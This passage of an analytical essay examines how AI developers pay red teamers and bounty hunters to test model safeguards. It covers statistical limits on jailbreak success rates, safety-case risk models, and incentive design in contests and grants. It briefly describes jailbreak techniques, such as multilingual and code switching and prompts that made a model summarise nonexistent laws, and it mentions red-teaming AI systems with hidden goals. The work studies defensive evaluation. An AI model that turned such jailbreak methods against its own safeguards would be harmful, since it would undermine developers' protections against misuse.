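If testers record every attempt and none succeeds, the developer can put a limit on the success rate. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

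(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p is about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

On level 5 of the APort Vault contest, all 853 usable attacks failed, which would put the success rate below about 0.35% if each attack were an independent trial. But if testers had only 50 ideas and reworded each about 17 times, and an idea's rewordings always succeed or fail together, there were only 50 independent trials and the limit rises to about 6%.

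It also matters who made the attempts. An expert might account for only ten of 1,000 failures. If her success rate is 10%, she will still fail all ten times in 35% of cases. An upper limit of 0.3% on the group's success rate therefore doesn't rule out a 10% rate for her.

If attempts aren't logged, the developer has to guess the number of trials, n. Nobody fully succeeded in Anthropic's early classifier bounty. If each of the roughly 183 active testers counts as one trial, the 95% upper limit on an active tester's chance of success is about 3/n, or 1.6%. Using all 405 invitations would lower the limit to 0.7%, but only by counting as failures 222 people who may never have tried. If only half of successful testers would report their success, the limit doubles to 6/n.

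Even a perfectly recorded test may be too small. If attackers will make M attempts after release, the developer needs p to be below 1/M to expect fewer than one success. Since the test only shows that p is below 3/n, n has to be more than three times M. For 100,000 attacks, testers would have to fail more than 300,000 times. And if one success gives attackers a universal jailbreak that they can share, later attackers won't have to search for one.

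### What an unclaimed prize is worth as evidence

Nobody may claim a prize because the safeguards are strong, or because nobody good tried very hard. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguards are weak, meaning that experts would break them about once per 200 hours. It knows that experts spent 600 hours without success. Weak safeguards would survive that long only about 5% of the time, so the chance that they are weak falls to

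(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 5%

Now suppose the developer knows only that nobody claimed the prize, and thinks there was a 20% chance that experts put in those 600 hours and an 80% chance that they did nothing. Weak safeguards would then go unbroken 81% of the time (80% plus 5% of 20%), so the chance that the safeguards are weak falls only from 50% to 45%.

How much an unclaimed prize shows about a model's safety depends mostly on how many hours people recorded trying to win it, provided they had the skills and access a real attacker might have and a good enough reason to continue. By the earlier break-even formula, an expert who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and expects a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 shouldn't spend more than 100 hours trying. An unclaimed $50,000 prize is therefore weak evidence about attacks that take longer, especially attacks by a government or criminal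 group for whom a jailbreak is worth more than that.

When OpenAI announced that its biology bounty would be permanent, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000 prize or how long people had spent trying. OpenAI may well have good records, but outsiders can infer almost nothing from the announcement about how safe GPT-5.5 was.

### Using the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some AI developers have begun exploring documents modelled on safety cases.

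UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists bug bounty platforms among the third parties that could gather evidence about safeguards, and includes tests on existing datasets and automated attacks as other ways to gather it. Under these principles, the developer should first specify what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then keep reassessing the safeguards after release. The institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have cautioned that running a bounty doesn't by itself make a model safer (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*).

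Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could use red teaming to estimate risk. They consider novice attackers with less than $30,000. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the model to fulfil them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled after each hour of work. It then adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban.

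The extra time matters because some attackers will give up. Clymer and colleagues calculate

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards change p(t). If an attacker needs r requests and could make Q a day without safeguards, the same progress now takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

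In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten novices a year attempt an attack that needs 30 requests. Without safeguards, they make one request a day, and anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. If 40% of them would persist for 30 days, the expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 a year. Suppose testers need two extra days to get each request past the safeguards. The project then takes 90 days, only 5% of novices persist, and the expected number falls to 0.05 a year. If novices would achieve 0.02 without any AI, the model adds 0.03 successful attacks a year. The developer compares the damage from these added attacks with the limit it has set.

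This result depends heavily on the testers. If a well-motivated attacker needs only half a day per request, the project takes 45 days. Perhaps 25% of novices would persist that long, which would raise the expected number of successful attacks to 0.25, five times the developer's estimate. The developer therefore has to argue in the safety case that its testers are more skilled than the novices, have at least the same access and resources, and have good reason to try hard.

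Clymer and colleagues propose using two groups of testers. Contractors would get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while bounty participants would be paid only for the requests they fulfil. Clymer and colleagues call the bounty payment "a proper incentive". It solves part of the near-miss problem, since a tester who gets four answers out of five is paid for four. But a participant who gets none has no reason to record her hours, which the developer needs to draw her curve. The contractors' wages can cover that record-keeping. The developer would also drop contractors who do much worse than the others, which could backfire. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, fewer participants found the best location when poor early results could end their game.

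UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case in which testing continues after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. A bounty is one possible way to monitor risk continuously. Testers may also search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month, by improving its safeguards or restricting access.

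Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available to everyone. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that needs one month to respond has about two months to find out about the jailbreak. If a bounty tester finds the same jailbreak on the first day and holds it for ten weeks hoping for a bigger prize, the response could come too late, unless the developer hears about it from someone else.

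## When does paying per finding work, and how should a scheme be designed?

Paying per finding lets a buyer use testers without knowing in advance which are good. The buyer pays nothing to a tester who finds nothing, and only spends time checking her reports. This is useful when skill is rare and hard to judge from a CV, as it often is among bug bounty hunters. Patrick Levermore noted in an early 2023 report on AI safety bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities that 22 people had each earned more than $1 million on HackerOne, while fewer than 1% of registered accounts had ever won a cash prize.

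Bounties have also attracted people to AI security. Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. At one event in Tokyo, testers submitted 70 valid reports and earned $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. But Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks as such, so these figures are evidence only about flaws that a buyer can count.

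The usual alternative in software is a penetration test, in which a company pays a security firm an agreed price to attack a system for a set time. Levermore cites Finifter and colleagues, who argued that bounties are cost-effective compared with other ways of finding vulnerabilities. In their Chrome data, Google paid about $193,000 a year for some 167 rewarded bugs, and the same money would probably have hired only one or two engineers. However, this leaves out the cost of triage and doesn't compare the bounties with a penetration test of the same software.

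Levermore describes a contest that OpenAI held in 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, so it spent about $7 per entry. One researcher told him that none of the entries revealed a new kind of failure, and that OpenAI's other tests had produced more useful examples. But the contest took OpenAI only 1% to 10% as much time as outside red teaming and audits of GPT-4, so it could have been much less useful than they were and still have been worth the effort.

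Pay per finding also gives testers no reason to test the model leniently. A developer's own staff might do so because a serious flaw can delay a release that their colleagues and their shares depend on. An outside firm on a fixed fee may do so because it wants the developer to hire it again. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, discuss this problem for red teams that test whether safeguards could contain an AI system with hidden goals. They suggest that developers could tie part of the team's pay to the flaws it finds, paying more for bigger flaws, and not give the team stock options in the developer. They call the right incentives an open problem.

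### When some of the work can't be measured

The best-known argument against tying pay strongly to results comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker who divides her time between two tasks when her employer can measure only one of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Paying red teamers per finding could similarly lead them to neglect coverage and careful write-ups, which a count of findings doesn't measure.

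For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their result for the best bonus comes to

bonus per hour of measured work = value of that hour − (value of an hour of unmeasured work × hours of unmeasured work it displaces)

Suppose an extra hour of hunting for violations is worth $100 to the buyer, an hour of recording what failed is worth $60, and each extra hour of hunting displaces half an hour of recording. The best bonus is then $70 per hour of hunting, which is the $100 gained minus $30 of lost recording. If an hour of recording is worth $200, the best bonus is zero, because the lost recording is worth as much as the extra hunting. A worker who dislikes risk should get a smaller bonus whenever luck affects her measured results.

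The formula assumes she will still do some of both tasks. If she finds them equally tiring, any bonus for hunting will lead her to spend all her time hunting. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer should then pay a fixed wage and no bonus if the rest of the work is worthless without the unmeasured task.

Whether coverage is essential depends on what the buyer wants from the red teaming. A developer that wants flaws to fix can use a working jailbreak without knowing what else the tester tried, but a developer that wants evidence for a safety case can't do much with findings unless it knows what the testers tried. So the argument for a fixed wage is strong when the buyer wants safety-case evidence and fairly weak when it wants flaws to fix.

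Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory assumes that people on a wage will do a useful amount of work and spend their time as the employer asks. That is reasonable for an employee, but less so for a stranger whose hours the buyer can't see. They predict that people who work from home will have more of their pay tied to performance, and note that a magazine might pay a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter by salary. Developers that pay bounties to outsiders and salaries to their own red teams roughly follow the theory.

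A buyer can also split the job between two people instead of changing the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest. For example, a bounty hunter could submit a working attack, and a salaried researcher could then find out how many kinds of forbidden instructions it unlocks. This would solve the problem that a bounty hunter who has collected her $200 has no reason to explore the weakness further. The drawback is that she probably understands the attack better than the researcher does.

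### Who should bear the risk of finding nothing?

Under a pure fee per finding, the tester bears all of this risk, although the buyer could usually bear it more easily. A tester who makes one long search with a one-in-four chance of success has a 75% chance of earning nothing. If a buyer funds 20 such searches, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all fail is only 0.3%.

| Form of pay | What it buys | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | How it tends to fail |
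|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | Time on assigned work, including records of failed attempts | Buyer | Testers coast, or go easy on a client who might rehire them |
| Research grant | A look at a target the buyer chose, by someone with a good record | Buyer, up to the size of the grant | Some people do little work, and newcomers can't get in |
| Prize for the first success | Attempts at one hard target | Testers | Good testers stay away if it looks hopeless, and nobody reports near misses |
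| Fee per finding | Confirmed violations | Testers | Testers reword old attacks and don't record failures |
| Base pay plus bonus | Some assigned work and some ambition | Both | A small bonus does nothing, and a large one brings back the faults of a fee |

Google has paid research grants alongside its software bounties since January 2015. It explained at the time that bugs were becoming harder to find, which could discourage researchers who spent time looking and found nothing. Under Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules*, a researcher receives between $500 and $3,133.70 before she starts and keeps it regardless of what she finds. She also gets the normal reward for any flaw she finds, and finding none doesn't affect her chances of another grant.

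Google considered raising its rewards but preferred grants, partly because it benefits from knowing which products were hard to find bugs in. But the survey in which researchers describe what they examined is optional, so Google may pay for some searches and learn nothing from them. A buyer that needs this information could hold back a third of the grant until the tester submits her notes.

One type of grant pays people to check whether a recent fix for a vulnerability worked. This would suit jailbreaks well, since retraining may fix them only partly. Google also offers grants for research into abuse of its products. *Announcing New Abuse Research Grants Program* (Hupa, Henson and Straka, 2021) introduced these as an experiment for Google's top researchers. Jailbreaking is closer to abuse than to coding errors.

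The grants are small. Google (2022) reported that it had awarded over $200,000 to more than 120 researchers in 2021, an average of around $1,700, which would pay for about 17 hours of work at $100 an hour. The Record reported that the total in 2022 was more than $250,000, compared with $4 million in bounties for Chrome and ChromeOS alone. Google has funded the grants for years, so it presumably finds them worthwhile, but we can't tell from these totals how many flaws or useful null results the grants produced.

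Grants also depend partly on bounties. Google gives them mainly to people who have already earned rewards, so its bounty program helps it choose grant recipients. Levermore thinks finding talented testers may be one of the main benefits of AI bounties, even if individual reports aren't worth much. An AI developer could use an open bounty to find good testers, then offer the best of them grants or hourly contracts for work that testers neglect under a bounty.

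### Caps and judging criteria

In August 2025 OpenAI held a contest to red team gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run. According to a copy of the rules by Sculley, Marks and Howard (2025), *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, each team could submit up to five findings, and ten winners would receive $50,000 each. Judges scored every finding from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

- how severe the harm was
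- how many people it could affect
- how new the finding was
- how easily someone else could reproduce it
- how much it taught people about methods of red teaming

A straight duplicate scored 0 for novelty and a simple variation scored 1. To score 10 for reproducibility, a team had to supply a program that demonstrated the problem automatically across variations. The judges also scored the clarity of the whole submission. These criteria reward much that a flat fee does not. Because of the cap, a team gained nothing from a sixth rewording.

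The rules don't include a formula for combining the scores, and the choice of formula would affect teams' strategy. If the judges added the scores up, a team with five mediocre findings worth 20 points each would beat a team with one outstanding finding worth 45. Clarity would contribute at most 10 points, compared with 250 for the findings, so teams would do best to submit all five findings allowed and spend little effort on the writing. If the judges considered only each team's best finding, teams would have a reason to concentrate on one finding.

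The contest also left almost all of the risk with the testers. It attracted over 5,900 participants, and more than 600 entries competed for the ten prizes, judging by the ranking in MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). The prize money averaged about $830 per entry, but at least half of the top 20 won none of it. Teams were, however, free to publish their findings after the deadline. One of the top 20, a team led by Shuo Chen, wrote up its attacks as *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-Based Safety Guardrails*. Allowing publication gives testers something of value even when they don't win. The non-disclosure agreements for biology bounties rule this out.

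Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning*, a contest on AI reasoning, used a tighter cap. Testers earned no extra points for breaking the same model on the same behaviour twice. The first person to break a model on every target behaviour in a round also earned a bonus. This bonus rewards testers for covering the whole list of behaviours, but a tester who breaks eight out of nine gets none of it, and neither does one who breaks all nine after someone else has.

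Requiring a minimum amount of evidence can also improve a finding, though testers may do no more than the minimum. The winner of the OLMo bounty's prize for best single submission describes this in *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The winner began with a jailbreak that switched between Japanese, a Python program and Korean. After the organisers added the higher tier, the winner turned to legal advice and found eight prompts that made OLMo summarise laws that didn't exist. The judges replied that the report was close to earning the larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. The winner invented more legal documents, submitted 12 new prompts to reach 20, and logged off.

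The extra 12 prompts mostly repeated the same trick with new documents. The judges learned that the failure was reliable, which is what they had asked for. To learn whether OLMo also invented medical research, they would have had to ask for that. McGregor and colleagues recommend rewarding systematic failures while keeping a limited reward for single examples, so that newcomers feel some progress.

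### Precise targets and their costs

Levermore found that organisers of other AI prizes preferred precise criteria. Established researchers will spend weeks on a problem if they know what would win, but they are less willing to trust a panel's opinion. However, precise criteria also make it easier to tailor answers to the grader, as Anthropic's early classifier bounty showed. A buyer could publish the criteria for the large prizes and let judges reject answers that satisfy the wording without posing any danger, but testers would then still have to trust the judges.

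Adam Gleave suggested a compromise to Levermore. A tester proposes a type of failure she thinks she can demonstrate. The organiser reviews her method and, if the result would be useful, offers a price for it in advance. She still earns nothing if she fails, but she knows how much she would earn for succeeding, and the organiser can steer people away from crowded areas. Someone has to read all the proposals, though, and a tester with a promising idea might hesitate to reveal it before she has a contract.

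Levermore also estimates the cost of three possible programmes.

| Programme | Prizes | Expected cost | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent body pays anyone who reveals a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 | 4 months |
| A developer's panel judges an open contest | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 | 1 month |
| About 20 vetted testers attack a private system for a week | Up to $100,000 | $260,000 | 6 months |

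The staff times are the sums of his individual items. His own totals are 1.5 months for the second programme and four months for the third. He wrote these estimates before most of the current bounties existed and describes some as guesses, so they mainly show that prizes are only part of the cost. In the third programme, travel and lodging come to $60,000, and background checks and recruitment take four months.

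He prefers the first programme but doubts that bounties will stay worthwhile as AI systems become more capable. For example, a tester who tries to prove that a model can run a phishing campaign might run a real one. He recommends reviewing the risks every year and giving testers less access if necessary.

### Can testers trust the buyer?

Rejecting or downgrading valid reports to save money is usually foolish when fees are small. If the fee is $500 and a valid report is worth $3,500, the buyer loses $3,000 for every later report that the tester takes elsewhere. The buyer is more tempted to withhold a single $50,000 prize, particularly if a non-disclosure agreement prevents the tester from showing anyone what she found. The people who judge reports may also want the model to look safe, so Balesni and colleagues' advice about stock options applies to them as much as to the red team.

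Some organisers keep a lot of power over their contests. The GSMA, a trade body for mobile network operators, ran a red teaming contest whose terms let it replace the judges and change the criteria at any time without notice. Its decisions were final, and it would not discuss them (GSMA, *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*). A tester deciding whether to spend a month on a contest with such terms has to allow for the possibility of unfair treatment, although the terms aren't evidence that the GSMA treated anyone unfairly.

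Gray Swan accepted appeals in its reasoning contest. Testers who won an appeal kept their original submission time, which matters when the first person to break a model gets a bonus. At the OLMo bounty, volunteer advocates helped participants discuss rejected reports with the panel. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest had seven judges, three of whom worked for OpenAI. The others included people from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

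Fixed prizes help too. If OpenAI had to award all ten prizes, its judges couldn't save the company money by marking harshly. A buyer that wants to pay per finding could get some of the same benefit by paying its whole budget to a third party in advance and agreeing that unspent money will go to charity.

Another option is to have an independent judge re-examine some of the rejected reports. Let a be the chance that the judge looks at a wrongly rejected report, F the fee, and P a penalty that the buyer pays in addition to the fee if the judge overrules it. A buyer that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

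P > F × (1 − a) / a

With a $500 fee and random checks on 10% of rejections, the penalty for rejecting a valid report has to exceed $4,500. If half of the testers whose valid reports are rejected will appeal, it only has to exceed $500. Appeals are more efficient than random checks because testers usually know which of their reports are good. But people with bad reports can appeal too, and answering them takes time, as Stenberg found with curl. A small deposit, refundable if the appeal succeeds, would discourage the weakest appeals.

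### Two ways to spend $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on outside testers, with triage paid for separately. It could offer 500 flat fees of $200, counting every working prompt as a finding. Or it could divide the money like this:

| Part of the budget | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $50,000 | 500 hours at $100 an hour, with 25 hours in each of 20 assigned areas, including a log and a short report |
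| Bonuses | $35,000 | Up to 2 severe weaknesses at $8,000, 8 moderate ones at $1,500 and 35 minor ones at $200 |
| Audits | $15,000 | $10,000 for other testers to search four of the areas again, and $5,000 for an independent judge to hear appeals |

For example, one area might be using role play to obtain code for cyberattacks. Under the mixed scheme, the developer pays one bonus per weakness, however many prompts exploit it. The next table shows the likely result in three situations, assuming that triagers can tell the weaknesses apart and nobody appeals.

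| What the testers discover | 500 flat fees | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Costs $0 and leaves no record of the search | Costs $60,000 and leaves records of 600 hours of searching |
| One moderate weakness that they can reword endlessly | Costs $100,000 for 500 examples | Costs $61,500 for one finding and the records |
| Two severe weaknesses and eight moderate ones | Costs $2,000 for the first example of each, and up to $98,000 for rewordings | Costs $88,000 for ten findings and the records |

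The flat fee looks worst in the second situation, but paying for at most five prompts per weakness would fix most of that and bring the developer's bill to $1,000. In the third situation, a flat fee for each weakness would buy the same ten findings for $2,000 instead of $88,000. But few skilled people would look for severe weaknesses at that price, so the third situation is much less likely under the flat fee.

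The mixed scheme's records are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a tester finds weaknesses at a steady average rate, 25 hours without success only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one every eight hours. If she and her colleagues spent all 500 hours on one area and found nothing, they could rule out a rate above one every 167 hours, but they would learn nothing about the other 19 areas. A developer mostly worried about biological weapons should probably assign far more of the hours to that area and accept thin coverage elsewhere.

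Base pay also lets testers coast. If one tester skips both of her assigned areas and invents her reports, an audit of four randomly chosen areas will include at least one of hers only 37% of the time. The developer would therefore need to check the logs in every area, which takes little effort, and save repeat searches for areas where the log looks sparse or the stakes are high.

The flat fee could suit a developer that wants hundreds of examples to train a safeguard, although $200 each is expensive. At the rates Ganguli and colleagues paid in 2022, $200 would have bought more than 100 conversations with crowdworkers. Most of those conversations would fail against a current model, but an automated attacker could reword the few that worked.

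None of the studies of paid testers described so far compared schemes like these two, so predictions about their results are guesses based on the incentives. A developer could run a fair test by randomly assigning testers to one scheme or the other, giving both groups the same model, and asking judges who don't know which group a report came from to count the distinct weaknesses. The developer would also need to record every tester's hours, including those of testers who find nothing.
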